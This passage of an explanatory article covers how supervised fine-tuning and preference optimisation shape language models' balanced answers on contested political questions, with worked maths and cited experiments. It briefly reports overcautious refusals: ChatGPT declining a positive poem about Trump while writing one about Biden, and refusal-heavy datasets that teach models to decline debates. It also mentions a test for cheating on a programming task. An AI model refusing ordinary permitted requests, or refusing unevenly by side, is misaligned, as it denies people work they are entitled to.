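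Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the base model's answers under their most informative prompts with the chat model's answers, using 30 pairs from each dataset. GPT-4 gave 2 points for a match in both content and format, 1 for a match in content alone, and 0 for little match. The prompted answers matched less well on ConflictingQA's contested questions, averaging 1.40 compared with 1.73 on LIMA-OE, and they departed from the chat model's style more often.

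### Format and ability

A year after the hypothesis appeared, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) argued in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that it holds for style but not for ability. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning questions, using increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000 for some tasks.

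Performance P grew with the number of examples D as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

Under this law, every tenfold increase in examples multiplies performance by the same factor, which would be about 1.26 if b were 10. Each added example helps less than the one before, but performance keeps improving as examples are added.

Format improved quickly and levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more data. Raghavendra and colleagues also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7 percent of the test problems and the mathematics-trained model solved 46.5 percent. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4 percent of the time. A judge model's ratings can evidently reflect an assistant's style rather than the quality of its answers, which is a reason for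 caution about URIAL's high ratings too.

Balance seems to involve both format and ability. Presenting two positions one after the other is largely a format, and a few examples may be enough to teach it. Finding the best argument for each position is harder, and so is recognising that a question is settled and needs only one answer. These abilities might keep improving with more training. But the experiments used tasks with checkable results, so we can't infer from them how much of balance a model learns from the first 100 examples.

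### How much a prompt has to supply

Part of this dispute is about words, since the original hypothesis left "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with something that researchers can estimate, namely the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. For a program with access to a model, this is:

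C(T, δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on T, using θ, is at least δ }

Here T is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's parameters and P a program. The same quantity without the model is C(T, δ), and the difference between the two is the amount of information the model contains about the task. The hypothesis is that many tasks that would need a very long program without a model need only a short one with access to a pre-trained model.

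In an example with invented numbers, the task is to answer questions about public policy. An answer scores 1 if it fairly presents the main positions and 0 if it doesn't. The target is for 90 percent of answers to score 1.

- *With no model*, the program must contain the grammar of English and the arguments about every policy, which might take 10 billion bits.
- *With a base model*, it might need only a few lines of code and a prompt of 4,000 characters, which is 32,000 bits at eight bits per character, plus a little for the code.
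- *With an aligned model*, it might need only the code that passes on the question, at perhaps 1,000 bits.

The base model supplies nearly all the information in this example. Alignment training mostly removes the need for the prompt.

The measure also helps to interpret the imitation experiment. A program must contain everything it uses except the question and the model, so summaries of the chat model's answers would count towards its length. At 50 words each, summaries for the 434 ConflictingQA questions would add 21,700 words, and every new question would need another. The URIAL prompt stays the same length for any number of questions, so it is better evidence for the hypothesis than the prompt with summaries, even though its answers matched the chat model's less closely.

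Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimated these lengths for mathematics, translation and instruction following. Their base models solved 2.6 to 29.6 percent of a set of school mathematics problems without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, OLMo 3 32B, to 72.2 percent. Reaching 78.4 percent took a program of about 150 kilobytes, and much longer programs brought no substantial improvement. A model can reach a good score with a little information but may need far more for the last few points, which is compatible with the gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found from extra data.

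Alignment training greatly shortened the programs needed. The base version of a smaller model, SmolLM3, reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. For the aligned versions of SmolLM3 and OLMo 3 7B, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes brought little further gain. Some of this reduction may be specific to the tests, because the developers included training examples for the mathematics and instruction-following tests in the alignment data.

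All these lengths are upper limits, since someone may find a shorter program. They also don't include the work of finding the program, so a short prompt might still take weeks to discover. The results come from tasks of a different kind, so applying them to contested questions is an extrapolation.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with a limited budget for sampling and search. The limit matters because a language model gives some probability to almost any text, so almost any answer is possible in principle. Training elicits an ability if it makes behaviour already in this set more frequent, and creates one if it adds new behaviour to the set.

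The highest share of neutral answers among the base models in *Whose Side Are You On?* was about 5 percent. If 5 percent of a base model's answers to a contested question are balanced, five samples will include at least one balanced answer 23 percent of the time, and 100 samples will do so more than 99 percent of the time. Training that makes balanced answers common therefore elicits an ability the base model already has. A balanced answer that relied on arguments missing from all the base model's samples would be better evidence that training had created a new ability.

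Li and Liu stress that the name of a training method isn't enough to tell which of these has happened. For example, supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers can teach a weaker model behaviour it wouldn't have produced on its own. The boundary also depends on the number of samples, the sampling method and the test for success.

### What training adds to a prompt

Even if a prompt can elicit balanced answers, it may not do so reliably. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. The table compares prompted base models with the aligned versions from the same developers.

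| Model | Base with URIAL, first turn | Aligned, first turn | Base with URIAL, second turn | Aligned, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompted models usually did somewhat worse on the first turn and much worse on the second. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because URIAL's examples all have only one turn. When they extended the examples to two turns, the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the aligned version's 7.73.

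The second turn matters for contested questions because a user may challenge a balanced answer or ask which side is right. These scores show that good behaviour in the first answer may not last, but MT-Bench measures general quality, so they don't show that a prompted model would stop giving balanced answers in the second turn.

Prompted base models are also more sensitive to sampling settings than aligned models are. URIAL's developers always picked the most likely token and penalised repetition. With those settings, Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL, so the settings explain part of the prompt's success. At temperature 1, with even very unlikely tokens allowed, the prompted model's score fell, while the aligned version's stayed much the same. On a contested question, an unlikely token near the start could make the rest of the answer one-sided.

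Adding more examples to the prompt only partly closed the gap. First-turn scores stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples, and second-turn scores got worse as Zhao and colleagues added more single-turn examples. Removing the general instructions made little difference. Neither did removing the sample questions but keeping their answers, which lowered Mistral's first-turn score only from 6.99 to 6.94. Replacing the answers with ones from unrelated kinds of task lowered that score to 4.13. The base models seem to have copied the style of the answers more than they followed the instructions. Showing a base model balanced answers might therefore work better than asking for them, although the experiment didn't test an instruction about balance.

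Fine-tuning on the same examples had longer-lasting effects than prompting. On Mistral, it matched prompting on the first turn up to about 50 examples and then continued to improve. On Llama 3.1 8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed thousands to catch up. But fine-tuning gave better second turns on both models, even though its examples had only one turn.

Alignment training also makes balanced answers the default. A base model needs the examples at the start of every conversation, and anyone who controls the prompt can remove them or substitute partisan ones. In Tam's comparison, the aligned version of Llama 3.1 presented both sides of the abortion debate without any examples.

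The reliability of that default depends on the training. The model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 examples could hold a conversation but failed in 15 of 42 turns. Adding 30 sample dialogues to its training data reduced this to 1 failure in 46 turns. They still found the model less robust than commercial assistants, because an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak answer.

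## How supervised fine-tuning teaches the balanced format

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, called demonstrations. This stores in the model's parameters what the URIAL prompt has to supply at the start of every conversation.

### The training objective

For a request x and a demonstration y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is:

L(θ) = − average over all pairs (x, y) of Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, θ)

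Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and p is the probability the model assigns to the demonstration's next token, given the request and the demonstration's earlier tokens. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, which makes the demonstrations more probable. Some developers also give the request's tokens a small weight in the loss. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021), an early OpenAI experiment on GPT-3, used a weight of 0.1 for the request and 1 for the answer.

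Each token adds −log p to the loss, so unlikely tokens add much more than likely ones. Suppose a balanced demonstration has 200 tokens, and the base model gives five of them a probability of 1 percent each and the other 195 a probability of 95 percent each. The five unlikely tokens add 4.6 each, or 23 in total, and the other 195 add only 10 in total, so the five account for about 70 percent of the loss.

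Lin and colleagues found that the tokens on which base and chat models differ are mostly stylistic and tend to come near the start of an answer. A balanced demonstration should therefore most strongly affect choices such as opening with "Supporters argue" or turning to the other side with "However". The arguments themselves need less change, because a base model can already continue them once the answer has started that way.

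The formula has no term for balance, so if a demonstration argues for compulsory voting, the same procedure makes such arguments more probable.

### How 80 answers can affect other topics

A model uses the same parameters to answer questions on every topic, so training it on a demonstration about school vouchers can also change how it answers a question about abortion. The mixture of authors described earlier suggests what that change might be.

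Suppose 10 percent of a base model's likely authors set out both sides and the rest are partisans, and a two-sided writer is three times as likely as a partisan to produce each balanced demonstration. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the two-sided writer start at 1 to 9 and triple with each demonstration. After five demonstrations they are 27 to 1, a probability of 96 percent. The calculation doesn't depend on what the demonstrations are about, so the shift would also apply to topics they don't mention. Real training adjusts parameters in small steps and doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, so the number five shouldn't be taken literally.

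Solaiman and Dennison showed that the number of examples needed can still be small. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on 80 questions and answers. A professional writer wrote the answers, which were 40 to 340 words long. Seventy questions were on broad topics such as history, science and government policy. The other ten were on subjects that the model had handled badly.

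The test set had 40 questions in eight sensitive categories, and 34 of them had no close counterpart in the training data. Human raters scored how well each answer matched positions that Solaiman and Dennison had written in advance. The fine-tuned models scored significantly higher than the base models in every category, and the largest models benefited most. Fine-tuning on passages from books and Wikipedia worked less well, so good prose alone doesn't explain the result. Solaiman and Dennison speculate that the fine-tuned models were drawing on text in the pre-training data that already had the desired character.

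One of the demonstrations uses the balanced format to answer a harmless question, "What makes a person beautiful?" It calls beauty subjective and then describes what "some people", "other people" and "still others" value. Political opinion was one of the eight categories, and its written position was "Nonpartisan unless undermining human rights or law". Ratings improved there too, but the category had only five test questions. Other positions were deliberately one-sided, such as opposing unconventional medicine as an alternative to medical treatment. The overall improvement therefore shows that the models learned a set of positions, only some of which called for balance.

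Fine-tuning can spread a political lean to unrelated subjects, just as it spreads a format. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an aligned OpenAI model, on 200 economics questions. One set of answers leaned right, another leaned left and a third was balanced, all in dry academic prose. A judge model then rated the fine-tuned models' answers on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, on a political scale from 0 to 1. The right-leaning set moved these answers 0.19 to the right on average, and the left-leaning set moved them 0.17 to the left. Answers to questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely moved. In Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, the shifts were smaller, at 0.04 and 0.09 respectively.

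Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples into a prompt for the original GPT-4.1. On new economics questions, the prompt produced most of the shift that fine-tuning had. On other subjects, fine-tuning moved the answers further than the prompt did. Part of that gap may come from the amount of data, since the fine-tuned model had trained on 200 examples.

The balanced economics answers also shifted the model to the right. Graham and colleagues conclude that these answers still had right-leaning implications relative to the original model. But if GPT-4.1 leaned left to begin with, perfectly balanced demonstrations could have had the same effect. Either way, balanced demonstrations on one subject can shift a model's stance on others.

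*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) identifies "general political neurons", which influence stance on several political topics at once, and proposes them as the mechanism by which stance spreads between topics. Inhibiting 5 percent of neurons during fine-tuning greatly reduced this spread. Its direction can still be hard to predict. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), training an aligned Qwen model to prefer certain sports teams changed its political answers for no clear reason.

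### What models learned from WildChat and Alpaca

Developers often choose an SFT dataset to teach a model to follow instructions, with no political aim. Bhatia and colleagues studied what such datasets teach models about contested questions. They fine-tuned four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion) and measured the models' stances at regular checkpoints.

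The questions came from 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier project. Bhatia and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase the prompts as plain questions, grouped them by meaning and kept 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. They drew 50 questions from each topic, 550 in all. To measure the model's stance on each topic at each checkpoint, they averaged the probabilities of support, neutral and oppose that GPT-4o assigned to the model's answers. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o 92 percent of the time.

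Drift magnitude is a stance's average probability at the end of a training stage minus its average probability at the start. Drift time is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before that average probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest value.

The results depended heavily on the dataset. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains tasks and answers that text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, generated from 175 human-written examples. The last two rows of the table show the change in Llama 3 3B's stance on immigration.

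| | WildChat | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 255,751 | 46,801 |
| Main stance of examples on the 11 topics | Neutral, 72.3% | Support, 67% |
| Change in neutral share | +0.38 | +0.01 |
| Largest reported change | Neutral, +0.38 | Support, +0.15 |

In each case the model moved towards the most common stance in its training data, and the other models and topics generally followed the same pattern. A developer who wants balanced answers therefore needs balanced demonstrations, because an ordinary instruction-following dataset won't necessarily teach balance.

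When Llama was trained on WildChat, the change in its neutral share had a drift time of 0.09, so it was almost complete within the first tenth of training. Three passes through WildChat take about 6,000 steps of 128 examples each. Bhatia and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, so the model had already trained on 64,000 examples by the first one. The shift may have happened well before then, but the experiment doesn't show how few examples would have been enough.

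The neutral label covers refusals as well as balanced answers. Bhatia and colleagues sorted 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62 percent were refusals and 38 percent were balanced. If that sample is typical, about 27 percent of the WildChat examples on these topics were balanced and 45 percent were refusals. A model that copied them faithfully would decline to take part in a debate more often than it would set out both sides. Bhatia and colleagues didn't sort the trained models' own neutral answers this way, so we don't know how much of the 0.38 rise came from balanced answers.

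The supportive stance in Alpaca has several possible explanations. Bhatia and colleagues connect it with machine-written datasets' tendency to be overly agreeable. The tasks may also leave little room for a second side. For example, a hypothetical task like "List five ways to reduce carbon emissions" assumes that reducing them is a good idea. Some of the 11 topics also aren't very contested, including racism, fair labour rights, and a topic on elections in which "support" means supporting democracy. A high neutral share on those topics would be a fault.

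### Instructions to the people who write and rate answers

People who follow written instructions can write balanced demonstrations. An early example is the set of positions that Solaiman and Dennison wrote for GPT-3. Solaiman and Dennison explain their choice to take positions on injustice by saying that "lack of a position is still a position".

OpenAI published part of its guidelines for ChatGPT in February 2023, after complaints that the system was politically biased. *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives "avoid taking a position on controversial topics" as an example of the guidance. OpenAI said it couldn't write instructions for every possible request, so it gave reviewers a few broad categories and relied on the model to generalise from their feedback. According to the post, these reviewers rated possible outputs, so the guidelines probably influenced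 the ratings used in later training as well as any demonstrations.

The guidelines dated from July 2022 and were updated that December. They had a section on "culture war" topics, which included abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights, according to *‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023). The news site Rappler reports that reviewers were supposed to let the model answer, but that it should offer to explain what different people and movements believe rather than choose a "correct viewpoint" itself. An answer that attributes each view to the people who hold it is close to the "Supporters say, opponents say" format of the invented balanced answer about compulsory voting.

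But the guidelines didn't require balance in every answer. Kopytoff notes that ChatGPT could argue for using more fossil fuels if a user asked it to. It wasn't supposed to argue for genocide or terrorist attacks in its own voice, but it could describe the arguments of historical people and movements. It was supposed to decline requests for hateful content. A dataset built on these rules would contain balanced answers, one-sided answers and refusals, and the model would have to learn when to give each.

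Models don't always learn those boundaries correctly. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump* (2023) reports that ChatGPT refused to write a poem about Donald Trump's positive attributes but wrote one about Joe Biden. Semafor's sources said that OpenAI had no rule or training specifically about Trump. One possible explanation in the article is that raters had marked down inflammatory answers, and the model had come to associate Trump's name with them. This anecdote is more about ratings than demonstrations, but it illustrates how a general instruction can affect the two political sides unevenly.

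### Balance and refusals from earlier chatbots

Developers can also copy demonstrations from an existing chatbot, which costs much less than hiring writers. The new model learns the older one's way of handling contested questions, whether or not the developer would have chosen it. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the WildChat dataset is mostly neutral because its answers come from GPT-3.5, which was known for refusals and neutral replies. If OpenAI's guidelines helped make GPT-3.5 neutral, they also affected the Llama and Qwen models that Bhatia and colleagues trained on WildChat, although OpenAI did not write them for those models.

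Comparing WildChat and Alpaca can't isolate the effect of the teacher, the model that wrote the answers, because the datasets also differ in their requests, size and style. Google DeepMind's June 2026 post *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes an experiment that isolates this effect. The researchers took 10,000 requests from the SFT data of the open model OLMo 3, collected answers from several teachers, and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash separately on each set of answers.

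One trait they tracked was date confusion, in which a model doubts that the year is 2026. It appeared when the training answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were the original OLMo answers to the same requests. The researchers then looked at 734 requests for which at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these requests with OLMo's removed the confusion. Deleting the requests had almost no effect, apparently because the model also learned the trait from Gemini's other answers.

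If refusals on contested questions spread in the same way, a developer couldn't stop a model from refusing just by deleting the refusals from a dataset like WildChat. Replacing them with balanced answers from another teacher would be more likely to work. But traits differ in how they spread. Negative emotion, which the researchers measured by repeatedly telling the model it was wrong, depended on the set of requests and hardly at all on the teacher. The experiment didn't measure balance, so we don't know which pattern balance would follow.

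### Gemini after SFT alone

Bhatia and colleagues found that the stances models learned from demonstrations during SFT changed little when the models were then trained with preference optimisation on two widely used datasets.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an earlier post from the same team, reports a similar result for much larger models. The researchers fine-tuned the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Google's SFT data alone, then compared them with the released models, which had gone through every stage of training. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating on a programming task. The researchers also looked for unwanted behaviour in responses to 50,000 real user prompts. They were surprised by how similar the SFT-only and released models' scores were.

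This makes it more plausible that SFT also determines how Gemini handles contested questions, but none of the tests measured political stance or balance. The closest was the test for unnecessary refusals, but its prompts were harmless requests that looked dangerous, not questions about abortion or immigration. Later training could also affect balance differently from the behaviours tested. For example, raters might care a great deal about whether an answer takes sides and reward balance more consistently than those behaviours.

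The researchers don't extend their conclusion to other model families, and they note that it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post suggested that Gemini's later safety training might be weak, in which case the result would be weak evidence about companies whose later training is more effective. Another asked how much of the effect came from pre-training. The researchers attribute the safety properties to pre-training and SFT together, and they give no scores from before SFT that would separate their effects. Bhatia and colleagues measured stance before and after SFT, but only in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

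## How preference optimisation can favour the balanced answer

Supervised fine-tuning teaches balance only if somebody writes balanced answers for the model to copy. In preference optimisation, raters choose between answers that already exist. A balanced answer can win most of these comparisons even if every rater has a favourite side, because it may be everyone's second choice. Whether it wins depends on who the raters are and which answers they compare. How balanced the model becomes also depends on how far training moves it from its starting point.

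### From choices to rewards

A reward model needs a rule that connects its scores to raters' choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to request x, then the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

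The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns a difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. Training looks for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable, by minimising:

loss = − average of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The language model then trains to maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

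average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, usually the model after SFT. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the answers that π gives. It is zero when each answer has the same probability under both models, and β sets how heavily divergence is penalised. The penalty limits the harm from an imperfect reward model and also preserves some variety in the answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that without it, the model could end up giving only a single high-reward answer.

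This objective has an exact solution. The best possible model would give each answer the probability:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A small β makes these factors larger, so the model moves further. (Some papers use β for the inverse of this quantity, so that a larger β means more movement.)

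PPO approaches this solution step by step. DPO avoids the separate reward model by solving the formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same request, so the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is a loss that depends only on the language model and its reference:

loss = − average of log σ(β log[π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)])

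In theory, then, PPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model and DPO have the same optimum.

### Two camps and a balanced answer

In an example with invented numbers, half the raters support compulsory voting and half oppose it. On the Bradley–Terry scale, each rater values an answer for their own side at 2, the balanced answer at 1, and an answer for the other side at −2.

| Comparison | Supporters | Opponents | All raters |
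|---|---|---|---|
| "Both" beats "yes" | 27% | 95% | 61% |
| "Both" beats "no" | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| "Yes" beats "no" | 98% | 2% | 50% |

The balanced answer is nobody's first choice, but it wins 61 percent of its comparisons with either one-sided answer. Supporters choose "yes" over it by a modest margin, while opponents almost always choose it over "yes". A 61 percent win rate corresponds to a reward lead of 0.45, so the reward model gives the balanced answer 0.45 and the other two answers 0.

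Suppose the reference model answers "yes" 50 percent of the time, "no" 40 percent and "both" 10 percent. The optimum then depends heavily on β:

| | Yes | No | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Optimum at β = 0.3 | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 5% | 4% | 91% |

At β = 0.1, the lead of 0.45 multiplies the odds of "both" by exp(4.5), or about 90. At β = 0.3, it multiplies them by only about 4.5. The same 61 percent preference among raters can therefore make "both" 91 percent of answers at β = 0.1 but 33 percent at β = 0.3.

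The reference model's starting share of balanced answers matters just as much. If it were only 0.1 percent, the same factor of 90 would raise it to just 8 percent, and in practice it might not rise at all. PPO learns from answers that the model samples, and the model would rarely sample a balanced one. Pairs for DPO often come from the SFT model too, so raters might never see a balanced answer. SFT matters because it first makes balanced answers common enough for raters to choose them.

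### When the balanced answer wins

With two equal camps, there is a simple condition for balance to win. Let a be the value raters give to their own side, b the value of the balanced answer and c the value of the other side. Against "yes", the balanced answer wins with probability σ(b − a) among supporters and σ(b − c) among opponents. The average exceeds one half when σ(b − c) is greater than 1 − σ(b − a), which equals σ(a − b). That requires b − c > a − b, or:

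b > (a + c)/2

The balanced answer therefore wins more than half of its comparisons when raters value it above the midpoint of the values they give the two one-sided answers. In the example, the midpoint is 0 and the balanced answer is worth 1. If raters found it evasive and valued it at −1, it would win only 39 percent of the time.

Real readers seem to meet this condition on most issues. The 7,434 Americans in the study by Stray and colleagues rated their approval of AI answers on a scale that runs from 0 to 1:

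| | Own side | Balanced | Other side | Midpoint of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative side of the issue | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.605 |
| Liberal side of the issue | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.615 |

Both groups rated the balanced answers well above the midpoint. Only 4 percent of balanced answers received very low ratings, compared with 14 percent of one-sided answers. But participants rated one answer per issue and never chose between two, so their ratings may not translate directly into win rates. Abortion could be an exception because conservatives marked down the balanced answers so heavily on that issue. Balanced answers would pass the test on abortion only if conservatives rated the liberal answers much lower than they did on the average issue.

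The condition also assumes that the two camps are the same size. If 80 percent of the raters support compulsory voting, the balanced answer still beats "no" easily, but it wins only 41 percent of its comparisons with "yes". A reward model trained equally often on all three pairs gives "yes" a lead of about 0.25 over the balanced answer. At β = 0.1, and with the same reference shares as before, the optimal policy answers "yes" about 98 percent of the time. Training has amplified the majority's view instead of the balanced answer, even though every rater values the balanced answer as much as before. With these values, the balanced answer beats "yes" only while supporters make up less than about 66 percent of the raters.

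### Preference learning as a voting rule

A reward model scores many candidate answers, so an answer's rank depends on more than one pairwise comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pooled choices ranks answers by a version of the Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count here is its average win rate against the other candidates. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows the central step of the argument, which is that at the best fit, the reward model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the actual one. An answer with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher reward.

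This rule can help the balanced answer. Suppose 68 percent of the raters support compulsory voting. "Both" narrowly loses to "yes", winning 49 percent of their comparisons, but it beats "no" so heavily that its average win rate against the two other answers is 61 percent, compared with 59 percent for "yes". The reward model therefore ranks "both" first. *Differential Voting* (2026) points out that a Bradley–Terry fit to a single pair follows the majority, and that the Borda pattern appears only when the fit combines many pairs.

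Halpern and colleagues report a classic criticism of Borda, that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly warns that it can underweight an intense majority preference in favour of a widely acceptable second choice. Whether this is a fault depends on the question. A widely acceptable answer on compulsory voting is arguably what a developer wants from a system that serves people on both sides, but when a question has a correct answer, a vague compromise could outrank it.

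Common ways of preparing the data can remove the balanced answer's advantage. Developers often have several people rate each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this leads to a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. If the panels are large and 68 percent of raters are supporters, "yes" wins both its contests and ranks first.

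The reward also depends on the mix of candidate answers. Suppose the pool again has 80 percent supporters, but 90 percent of the candidates argue "no" in slightly different words. "Both" beats "no" 82 percent of the time and "yes" beats it 79 percent of the time, so "both" now has the higher average and the higher reward, although no rater has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity a particular risk for language models, which readily produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

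Real reward models can also depart from the voting rule, because one set of parameters scores every answer to every request. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some simple reward models can rank one answer above another even when all raters prefer the second.

### Disagreement hidden in the reward

The 61 percent win rate in the example combines a group that chooses balance 27 percent of the time with one that chooses it 95 percent of the time. The win rate and the reward could be the same if every rater mildly preferred balance. Likewise, "yes" and "no" get equal rewards, as they would if nobody cared about the subject. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per rater isn't enough to distinguish general indifference from an even split between strong opposing preferences, though two are enough under certain assumptions about the raters.

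Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean information that affects a choice but never reaches the reward model. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of the customers have high incomes and tend to prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The few students who need the grant lose much more than everyone else gains, but each choice counts equally however much the rater cares.

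Raters often disagree in real preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several raters compared each pair of answers, and found that preferences diverged on 39 percent of the pairs in one and 24 percent in the other. The disagreement was mostly about matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request, rather than politics. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other replies in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Neither answer picks a metal, so a rater's choice between them reflects a preference about length more than a preference for balance.

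Reward models' scores often barely reflect this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict each answer's helpfulness score on a five-point scale. Its scores for the two answers in a pair differed by 1.57 on average when raters agreed on the better one, and by 1.34 when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Training on such rewards pushes a language model towards one side almost as strongly when raters are divided as when they agree.

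One remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on data in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then scored each answer by the bottom 1 percent of its predicted range, which penalises answers that do very badly by some raters' standards. With one version of the method, the harmful answer scored higher on 13.4 percent of manipulative prompts, down from 32.1 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2 percent.

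In the voting example, a cautious score like this would favour balance even with 80 percent supporters, because the lowest value anyone gives "both" is 1 and the lowest for "yes" is −2. But it also gives small groups something like a veto. If 2 percent of raters detested the answer that the earth is round, a score based on the bottom 1 percent would mark it down too. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

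### What common preference datasets do to stance

Preference optimisation could favour balanced answers if raters compared them with one-sided ones. Bhatia and colleagues tested what it does with data that developers actually use. They further trained the models they had fine-tuned on WildChat and Alpaca, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a relative of DPO that has no reference model and instead requires a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected answers. The preference data came from UltraFeedback, which contains answers scored for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, and HH-RLHF, which contains answers compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each dataset supplied 60,908 pairs.

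Stances changed little overall, but they changed more for UltraFeedback. The table shows the change in the average probability of a neutral stance.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Neutrality fell in all nine cases. Most of the falls are small compared with the 0.38 rise that SFT on WildChat produced for immigration, but a fall of 0.24 isn't negligible. With PPO and SimPO, support rose by nearly as much as neutrality fell, while DPO mostly increased opposition on immigration and climate change. The fall in neutrality may not mean that the models gave fewer balanced answers, because the neutral label also covers refusals, which helpfulness ratings could easily discourage.

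The small changes seem to come mainly from the data. Bhatia and colleagues measured the difference in stance between the chosen and rejected answers and found that it was very small for most pairs in both datasets. The answers differed mainly in length, tone and style. A pair of balanced answers gives the reward model no information about whether raters like balance.

When the candidates come from the SFT model, successful SFT leaves fewer pairs that compare a balanced answer with a one-sided one. If a model gives the balanced answer 90 percent of the time and argues for each of two sides 5 percent of the time, only 18 percent of random pairs will contain one balanced and one one-sided answer. SFT has to make balanced answers common enough for raters to see them, but if nearly every answer is balanced, raters have few one-sided answers to compare them with.

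### One-sided pairs with a large difference in stance

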